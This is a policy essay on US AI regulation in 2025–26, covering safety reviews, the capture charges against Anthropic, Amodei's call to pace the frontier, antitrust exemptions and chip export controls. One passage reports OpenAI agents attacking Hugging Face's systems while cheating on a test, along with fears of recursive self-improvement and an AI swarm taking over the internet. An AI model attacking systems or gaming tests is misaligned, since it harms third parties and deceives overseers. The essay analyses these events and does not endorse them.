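The draft order of May 2026 included a 90-day review. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks feared even voluntary testing by security agencies would become licensing in practice.

Ninety days is a third of a nine-month lead and half of a six-month one. But whether the review would shorten the lead by that much depends on what the developer does in the meantime. The table is based on the assumptions that Chinese developers keep up their pace and that the review takes the full 90 days.

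| What the developer does | Effect of the review | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all development until the review ends | Each model sets the company back another three months | 33–50% per model |
| Keeps developing, but would otherwise have released the model at once | Every release is three months late | 33–50%, once |
| Keeps developing, and would have waited 30 days anyway | Every release is two months late | 22–33%, once |
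| Keeps developing, and would have waited 90 days or more anyway | No delay | None |

A company has little reason to stop development during a review, because its researchers can train the next model while officials test the finished one. Each release then comes later than it would have, but the delays don't accumulate. If development did stop during each review, two reviews would use up a six-month lead and three would use up a nine-month one. If it continues, the American lead in released products shrinks only once, and American companies need not lose any of their lead in what they can build.

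How much a government review would delay a release also depends on how long the company tests its own model. Altman told senators in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 after training it. A 90-day government review during that time would not have delayed the release. Companies under more pressure to release may spend less time testing, and a review could then delay them.

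Sacks has accepted part of this reasoning. When Trump signed the revised order in June, Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). His claim makes sense only if a review can overlap with work the companies would do anyway. By his account, the longer review would have delayed releases by at most about 60 days.

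A late release could still set a company back by more than the length of the delay. Altman argued in 2025 that companies improve their products by watching people use them for difficult tasks, and that rivals find this advantage hard to copy. He also complained that Europeans get new OpenAI features late because of a long approval process. Such delays hurt European users and American sales, but he did not say that OpenAI stopped developing while Europeans waited.

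Two effects would reduce the loss from a delayed release. Mahmood testified that Chinese companies copy American models by opening accounts and querying them in bulk. If so, a later release also delays the copying. Security agencies would also have had the model during the review, so the delay would have affected mainly commercial customers, although access for testing is not permission to use the model in the field.

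### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman has testified both for and against prior approval. In May 2023 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked him which reforms he would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses, safety tests required before deployment, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape. He wanted lighter treatment for small companies and open-source projects, and he said the license was meant for future systems approaching AGI, not the models of that time.

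Altman was already worried about China when he thought requiring a license was worth the risk. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman's first example was that it might slow American companies enough for China or someone else to progress faster.

Two years later Cruz asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be to winning the race. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Smith and Su agreed. Altman also said he didn't think the country needed NIST, its standards agency, to set AI standards, though it could be helpful. He still supported some regulation, telling Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and agreeing with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk.

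He says he learned from experience. He told Schatz that as he understood more about "how the world works", he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". His main example was the European delays. Chinese competition may have mattered too, since he told Cruz that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". Someone who always saw a tradeoff between safety and speed could honestly change sides as the lead narrowed.

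A critic can attribute the change to OpenAI's interests. By 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users and OpenAI had announced a $500 billion infrastructure project, so delays would have cost it far more. Politics had also changed. Altman agreed in 2023 with Senator Lindsey Graham, who favored a license, and in 2025 with Cruz, who opposed one. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the witnesses' call for "light touch" rules as a call for "essentially no rules at all", and complained that the witnesses hardly mentioned catastrophic risks. While stressing the importance of American products, Altman admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit".

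Both explanations may be partly true, and the two hearings don't provide enough evidence to choose between them. Altman raised China in his 2023 testimony while asking for a rule, which is evidence against the idea that he only ever raised it to block rules. But his later explanation is incomplete. He described European delays to products he considered "quite safe", whereas the license he proposed would have covered only the most powerful models. He never said what he had learned that made a license wrong for those models.

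### What companies know that officials don't

Defenders of industry advice can also point out that companies understand AI better than the officials who would regulate it. Kennedy asked the 2023 witnesses to assume that many members of Congress don't understand AI and might regulate it badly anyway. After Altman described the licensing agency he proposed, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

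The shortage of expertise extends beyond Congress. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the American and Chinese governments, officials with authority over AI often lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that authority often doesn't extend to the people who know how to test them. Without advice from companies, officials might ban something harmless or require a test that doesn't work.

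Some of this advice is specific enough to check. Smith told the 2025 hearing that Microsoft usually gets state and local permits for a data center in six to nine months, but that a federal wetlands permit takes 18 to 24 months. Microsoft would gain from a faster permit, but a senator could compare his figures with government records. A developer's claim that a safety test would take too long is much harder to check if no one else has run the test.

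Officials can also reduce their dependence on companies. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned in 2023 that companies would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked scientific expertise, and said Congress should pay for that expertise. In 2025 Senator Ben Ray Luján reintroduced a bill to improve the government's own ability to test AI.

Expertise in building AI also doesn't make a company an authority on China. OpenAI knows how long it takes to evaluate its own models, but it has no obvious advantage over American intelligence agencies in judging what Chinese laboratories have not yet released. When Cruz asked how close China was, Altman said it was "very hard to say how far ahead we are".

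## Companies that ask for rules: the capture charge and the national security case

Altman asked senators for a licensing system in 2023, but by 2025 he opposed prior approval. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 it supported state laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. He also believes a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger.

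Neither of the views described so far explains this combination well. If companies warn about China to keep safety rules voluntary, Amodei should not be asking for binding ones. If competition with China makes binding rules too expensive, it is odd that a company with so much to lose from Chinese competition wants them. Sacks and others say Anthropic wants the rules because they would hurt its rivals.

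### How safety rules could protect the largest developers

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President Vance, speaking in Paris in February 2025, suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush their future competitors. He did not name a company. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Fortune (2026) reports that he later accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses.

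The accusation rests on the fact that compliance can take a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year for testing, auditors and lawyers. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million, and the smaller company's investors may put their money elsewhere. The large company would then have one fewer rival, which could easily be worth more than the $20 million, so it can profit from the rule overall.

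Legislators can exempt small companies, but the burden then falls on companies that are about to cross the threshold. A start-up that has just raised enough money to train its first frontier model would face the whole cost at once, with little revenue to pay for it. If the law defines the threshold as a fixed amount of computing power, it will cover more companies each year as computing gets cheaper.

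Companies that help write a standard have a further advantage. If officials base a required test on what Anthropic already does, Anthropic can comply at little extra cost while a rival has to reorganize. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* argues that the June 2026 framework suits Anthropic in this way, because the company already works on the principle that more powerful models need stricter controls. But the framework is voluntary, so rivals can stay out.

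Developers of open models, who publish the weights for anyone to use, might suffer most from such rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. It quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summarized Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition."

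This complaint reflects a real difference between closed and open models. Amodei wants regulators to be able to reverse a release as well as block one. Anthropic can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, because it runs its models on servers that it or its partners control, but a developer that has published its weights cannot get them back. A cautious regulator would therefore demand more evidence before approving an open model, even if the written rule were the same for everyone. Start-ups that build products on free models could also lose their supplier, even if the law exempts the start-ups themselves from testing.

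Fear of China could push policy the same way. American officials allege that Chinese companies trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that advocates worry that treating distillation as theft of intellectual property could lead to restrictions even on open models built independently. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", but presented it as a reason for a national framework to evaluate new models.

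Critics are less convincing about how Anthropic came to want rules. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner describes a familiar pattern in which young industries oppose regulation until they are large, then use it to "pull the ladder up". Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern well, because Amodei was already recommending AI regulation to the Senate in July 2023, when the company was much smaller. But it was already one of the few frontier developers, so it could still have expected to gain from rules that kept others out.

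None of these critics has produced evidence of intent comparable to Zuckerberg's notes from 2018. *Anthropic Armageddon* makes its case "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations", and so infers the purpose of the rules from who would gain from them, as Stigler did with the railroads. Carpenter and Moss would not accept that inference as proof of capture.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

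The size of any advantage depends on what the companies asked for. Amodei set out Anthropic's proposals in three essays in 2026.

| Date | Proposal | Who would have to comply | Main cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Disclosure of safety procedures and tests, with incident reports | Large developers, under state laws and a possible federal standard | Staff time and embarrassing disclosures |
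| June 2026 | Mandatory outside testing, and a government power to block releases | Developers of models above a threshold of computing power | Delay, or the loss of a finished model |
| September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside each company, and agreed limits on the rate of progress | Frontier developers in democracies, followed by an attempt to include other countries | Outsiders' access to its training methods, and slower development |
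| November 2026 | A law that combines risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed | Frontier developers | All of the above, with legal force |

Anthropic responds to the charge about small rivals by saying that the rules would not apply to them. California's SB 53, one of the state laws Anthropic supported, imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that outside testers examine models above the threshold for just four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. He also wanted safeguards against political favoritism in decisions to block a model.

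These limits would protect most start-ups, because very few train models on that scale, but they would do less for a well-funded newcomer or a developer of large open models. Amodei told critics on X that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". According to Fortune, he added that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies.

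A company that sought a government power to block models in order to handicap its rivals would also risk being handicapped itself, because it can't control who uses that power. The government's toughest action against a developer in 2026 was the export controls on Anthropic, which Axios describes as an effective licensing regime. Anthropic might still accept the risk if it expected to pass the tests more easily than others, or if it thought the dangers were real.

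In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios wrote that the June proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Sacks made the first accusation when he criticized Amodei that August.

### The call to slow down

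On September 12, 2026, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve AI more slowly. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

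His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

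Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Altman promised to do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Parekh (2026) noted in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

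The call followed months of pressure from the companies' own employees. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a staff petition that summer. One signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said developers had to coordinate to survive. A few days before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic researcher announced that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were acting irresponsibly. Employees who resign in protest give up a salary, so their warnings are harder to explain as a commercial strategy, which is evidence that some of the fear inside these companies is sincere. It is weaker evidence about the executives, who may share the fear or may be trying to keep their staff.

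Amodei expected Anthropic to keep its position under the plan. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic can read this as an admission that the slowdown would protect the leading companies. The same sentence also shows why he wanted coordination, since a company that slowed alone would lose customers to those that didn't.

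In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a legal speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving themselves. Anthropic was already operating a 14-day version of that limit internally, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He accepts the China argument against stopping, but thinks the competition leaves enough room for binding rules that slow development.

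### Critics who think the proposals are too weak

Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strict. Other critics suspect that the companies want to avoid strict rules by offering weak ones.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them, while an evaluator invited by a company has no such backing.

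This objection applies more to what Anthropic did on its own in September than to what Amodei asked governments to do, since he wanted them to require evaluators at other frontier companies and proposed a federal law two months later. However, the companies got the voluntary accord that month, which Amodei's November essay credits with recommending similar steps across the industry.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called the executives' apocalyptic warnings a "misdirection play". He complained that Altman and Amodei talk like passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent, although they run the companies that create it. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue more generally in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use work they present as AI safety, such as model evaluations, to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. If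 they are right, an executive can sincerely support safety research and still weaken oversight, because officials come to treat the company's own tests as a substitute for a rule.

The two groups of critics can both be right about the same proposal only if it is badly designed. A rule too weak to restrain Anthropic would usually be too weak to ruin its rivals, unless it required expensive paperwork but never stopped a dangerous release. Small companies would then pay for a system that did little for the public, which is a good reason to examine what the tests would measure and who could act on the results.

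### The request for an antitrust exemption

Amodei's second step faced an obstacle in antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then tend to pay more for less. A court could view an agreement among AI developers to improve their models more slowly in much the same way, even if the developers made it for safety reasons. Felstead (2026) had raised the problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause.

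Congress was already considering a narrow solution. In July, Democratic Senator Adam Schiff and Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill.

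An agreement to slow down would need more than that. OpenAI can warn Anthropic about a dangerous flaw without limiting what either company releases, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models would make customers wait longer for better ones. In September Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. The Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, understood this as a request for antitrust waivers.

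Nine days after the essay appeared, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit may fail, since praising a rival's essay is not obviously an agreement, but it gave the companies a reason to want legal protection before they agreed on anything specific.

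AI companies then approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging," after the business term for whatever protects a profitable company from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main federal antitrust enforcers, also doubted the companies' sincerity. He questioned why they were asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

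Ferguson has a point, because a company that gets binding limits from the government doesn't need a private agreement. Asking for both could mean that the companies prefer limits they would control, or that they don't expect Congress to act in time. Amodei had complained in June that legislation can take several years, during which AI could change beyond recognition. An exemption could allow a private agreement in the meantime.

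Whether an agreed slowdown would protect the leading company from competitors depends on what the companies agree to limit. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and both agree to improve at half their usual speed. The follower will now need 12 months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader's advantage lasts longer. If they agree instead that nobody goes beyond a certain level of capability until outside evaluators approve, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei's September plan contains elements of both, because he wants to limit the rate of progress and have evaluators confirm that companies have taken enough time to make each model safe.

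If companies outside the agreement are free to continue at full speed, they could overtake the signatories, and the agreement would do little for safety or for the signatories' market position. If the government makes everyone comply, the agreement may reduce the danger, but newcomers also lose their best chance to catch up. Parekh described the companies as proposing to slow themselves and asking the government to "make it stick, for everyone". The plan would need that enforcement to work, so asking for it doesn't by itself show whether a company's motive is safety or profit. The design of the limits would be better evidence, particularly whether the companies or the government set them.

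Some people who favor regulation also resisted the request. Hanley and Rao called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thought that existing law left the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection or fell within ordinary principles.

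### Why competition with China might call for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules can also argue from Sacks's fear of China. They say a technological lead is useful only if the country keeps it, and that companies won't protect it well enough on their own.

The clearest case is the theft of model weights. A frontier model may cost an enormous sum to train, but if Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, China would gain most of the benefit without the expense. The company would lose some sales, but much of the damage would fall on the rest of the country, so the company has less reason to pay for security than the government would like. A company that paid for very strict security might also fall behind a less careful American rival. A binding rule would solve both problems by making every frontier developer meet the same standard. In June Amodei proposed mandatory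 protection for weights, regular tests of whether companies' systems can be broken into, and cooperation with the government against foreign attackers.

The case for mandatory testing is less direct. Testing might reveal that a model could help an enemy attack American infrastructure, or that criminals can get around its safeguards. It could also help American companies sell abroad, since customers are more likely to depend on a product that an independent tester has checked. A serious accident could lead foreign governments to turn to Chinese suppliers. It is uncertain how much trust a mandate would add, though, because companies can hire outside testers without one.

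Amodei links these rules to competition with China. He thinks American developers can slow down for safety only while they have a comfortable lead, and that restricting China's access to advanced chips would preserve that lead. If he is right, chip controls would give developers time for safety testing.

Amodei wrote that the lead matters because a country three years behind in powerful AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. But Sacks and Mahmood put the American lead at six to nine months. Amodei's comparison therefore describes an advantage that the United States doesn't have, and that tighter controls would have to create. An official can't learn from it how much security the present lead provides, or how much would be lost if developers spent an extra month on tests.

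Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. He asked which capabilities count as a lead, and how a small advantage in a model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also saw a contradiction, because an AI powerful enough to outweigh all these other factors may be difficult for the country that builds it to control. Amodei could answer that this is why he wants safety rules as well as a lead.

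The national security case also has gaps. Protecting weights wouldn't prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers. An opponent could also accept rules against theft while rejecting a test that delays releases. Someone who worries only about China therefore has a stronger reason to support security requirements than to support Amodei's whole program.

### Chip export controls as a test

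Anthropic and Nvidia take opposite positions on chip export controls, and each presents its position as the way to beat China. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that Chinese developers can't get the computing power to catch up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that controls push Chinese customers toward domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and that the United States leads best when the rest of the world builds on American technology.

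Each company would also benefit from the policy it recommends. Nvidia would sell more chips if the controls were looser. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy those chips, and it needs many chips itself. An official therefore can't decide which company to believe based on financial interest or warnings about China.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned it that May and pursued chip deals with Gulf states. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reports that officials hoped to crowd China out of the region, and that the deals would also help chip companies make up for sales lost to export controls. Ben Buchanan, a key architect of the diffusion rule who was by then at Anthropic, opposed the deals. Both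 Buchanan, who wanted to sell fewer chips, and the officials who wanted to sell more were trying to limit China's power.

Congress was also divided over the question. In 2025 the Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American companies before selling them to China and other adversaries, but congressional leaders left it out of the final defense bill that December. The same month, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

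The result was a compromise, the H200 rule that the Commerce Department published in January 2026. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the rule adopted the core principles of his bill. Banks has a reason to claim credit, but if he is right, Nvidia gained access to Chinese buyers and supporters of controls gained some priority for American ones. By the preference attainment method, policy moved toward Nvidia, because the company could now apply to sell a chip that the previous rules had kept out of China. Trump also wanted the revenue and a better trading relationship with China, so this shift is not a measure of Nvidia's influence.

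Supporters of tighter controls then returned to Congress. In June Amodei credited existing controls with much of the American lead and endorsed two bills, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to a July 2026 news report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, both bills and the Chip Security Act were expected to enter the Senate's defense bill through an amendment. The report described this as a big win for China hawks, though the defense bill's fate was still uncertain. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three with significant bipartisan support.

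The OVERWATCH Act would require a license for each export of advanced chips to countries of concern and forbid blanket approvals. It would also direct the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Its supporters therefore use the race with China to defend a binding rule that would reduce sales for one of America's most valuable companies. Fear of China has led more easily to rules restricting what China can buy than to rules restricting what American developers can release.

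The argument between the two companies was still unsettled in December 2026. In November Amodei was still urging the government to hold "the line on export controls" while seeking safety agreements with China. In the first week of December, according to Parekh, Huang briefed two House committees in private and was due to appear in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

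## The case that officials and events decide, not companies

Another explanation is that companies have much less influence on policy. In this account, officials already believed the United States was competing with China over AI, and companies learned to repeat that belief. When an election or an alarming event then changes policy, the companies that wanted the change appear to have caused it.

### How the race framing began in government

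American defense officials saw China as a rival in AI before China had a national AI plan. Robert Work became deputy secretary of defense in 2014 and began promoting the "Third Offset", an effort to use AI and other new technologies to counter Chinese and Russian military advances. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that treating China as a strategic competitor went against official thinking at the time, and that Silicon Valley had little interest in selling to the military. Work was trying to win over technology companies, so he is unlikely to have got his view of China from their lobbying. A Pentagon history office sponsored this research, so it may be generous to officials.

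The Pentagon budgeted up to $15 billion for experiments in 2017, and Breaking Defense reported that its planners were settling on technologies related to AI. The Obama administration had published a national plan for AI research in October 2016, according to Paul Scharre's preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). China's State Council released its own plan nine months later. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that developed countries were already making it a national strategy, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It also acknowledged that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips.

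One company did influence these events, though not by lobbying. In March 2016 a Google system beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in front of more than 280 million viewers, most of them Chinese. In Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, the technologist Kai-Fu Lee says the match "lit a fire under the Chinese technology community".

By November 2017 an executive and a former official were giving the same warning. Eric Schmidt, who headed Google's parent company, predicted that China would catch up in about five years and then pass the United States "extremely quickly". Work, who had just left the Pentagon, agreed that the country needed a national strategy and compared the situation to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, according to Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017). Schmidt already chaired a Pentagon advisory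 board. In the same talk he complained that immigration policy kept out Iranian computer scientists he wanted to hire.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, with Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair, according to CRA's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021). In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, part of the commission's 2021 report, Schmidt and Work told Americans that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing, and expected the eventual cost to reach hundreds of billions. The letter doesn't argue against safety rules.

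### The October 2022 chip controls

The chip controls are the best evidence that officials can act against powerful companies. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the controls to Trump's first term. In 2020 his administration extended a rule that let Washington block sales of foreign goods made using American technology, and used it against the Chinese company Huawei. Researchers at the commission and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, then proposed using American control of chipmaking technology to hold back Chinese AI.

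Several of those researchers joined the Biden administration, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan, Jason Matheny and Chris McGuire. As early as the presidential transition, they had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and China's military exercises around Taiwan that August made his officials want to act quickly. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the restrictions the administration announced on October 7, which stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their most advanced AI chips to China.

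Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and the US government banned them a year later. Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department had proposed letting the company sell roughly equivalent chips, but the White House and three other agencies refused. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although Nvidia's sales there grew.

American makers of chipmaking equipment did better. They also protested, but according to a person familiar with the talks, they cooperated enough to persuade many officials to write narrow rules. They kept much of their Chinese business. A former Commerce official thought Nvidia might have had more say over where the government set limits if it hadn't opposed having any. Companies could therefore influence the details of a policy whose purpose officials had already chosen.

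That changed in Trump's second term. By September 2025 the White House had closed the security council office that helped design the export controls, and the Commerce Department's export bureau had lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff. Jensen Huang of Nvidia could now appeal directly to the president, who agreed to let the company sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump called the chip "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded like Nvidia's private talking points. Officials may resist companies more successfully when they have their own experts.

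### What presidents and parties already believe

Biden and Trump both wanted to beat China but drew opposite conclusions about regulation. Biden's senior advisers told Axios reporters that every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI, according to Transformer. Biden nevertheless ordered developers to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that success would come from building AI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

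The two presidents' views on regulation explain the difference between their policies better than the warning about China does. If that warning decided whether rules were binding, their policies should have been more similar. Companies also expect elections to matter. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

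But companies can influence elections. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that the AI industry donated heavily to Trump on the promise that he would leave the technology alone. Donors who help elect a president already opposed to regulation influence policy without changing the president's mind.

### The Mythos shock

On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed giving AI companies largely free rein so they could outpace Chinese rivals. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in software, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because hackers could use it too.

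Less than four weeks later, the White House was considering an order that would have several agencies test new models for safety. Its cyber office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it two months earlier, but the White House was now writing guidance to let agencies use the company's new models.

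Axios reported that the White House still saw winning the race with China as an existential priority. Officials came to consider a safety review because they now had to weigh the risks of delay against the danger of a major cyberattack, which national security officials feared.

Mythos probably wasn't the only cause. A source told Axios that work on the Pentagon testing plan began before Anthropic released the model. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week, also pointed to new AI rules in other countries and to David Sacks's departure as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks's exit can support either side, because an official who opposed regulation had left and Silicon Valley had lost a way to reach the president.

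The shock came from a company, because Anthropic chose when to disclose what Mythos could do and how to describe it. A developer that had kept quiet about the same ability might have caused no alarm. The danger also did not determine the government's response. Officials considered options ranging from a formal review to early access with no power to block a release. They briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on these plans, and in May industry figures fought over the resulting order.

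### Why a divided industry makes influence look larger

Suppose two companies always ask for opposite decisions, and an official chooses between them by tossing a coin. Each decision will give one of the companies what it wanted. After ten decisions, each company will probably have won several times, and a critic could convincingly attribute any of those wins to the company's influence, though neither company had any.

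The AI industry is often divided on policy. Anthropic wants stricter chip controls, but a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them, according to Transformer. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* describes rival super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies sometimes agree, as in May 2026, when both supported an Illinois bill requiring AI developers to produce safety reports.

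To show that a company has influence, a critic would need to find that it wins more often than the officials' own views would predict. But disagreement between companies doesn't show that they lack influence, because two strong lobbies can cancel each other out. Companies that disagree over a proposal may also all oppose a stricter alternative, which officials then never consider.

### Executives and philanthropists inside government

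The government's conclusions came partly from people with ties to the industry, which weakens the case that it reached them on its own. Eric Schmidt had run Google before he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its members included the chief executive of Oracle, Microsoft's chief scientist, the head of AI at Google Cloud and Andy Jassy, who would soon become Amazon's chief executive. Some of these companies sold cloud computing or AI, and the commission recommended that the government buy much more of both. The members from Google and Microsoft abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations have also come from, or gone to, organizations with a stake in AI policy.

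Safety-minded philanthropy had influence under Biden too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spends money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, partly to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. According to Transformer, it funded the think tanks CSET and RAND, as well as the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, led CSET, served on the commission and then advised Biden's White House on national security and technology.

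This influence doesn't fit the usual picture of industry capture, because the chip controls cost Nvidia sales and a foundation has no obvious way to profit from them. But Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic favors the controls. The grants are also not proof that the foundation changed policy. It may have funded researchers who already held these views, and the first Trump administration had used similar controls without those researchers.

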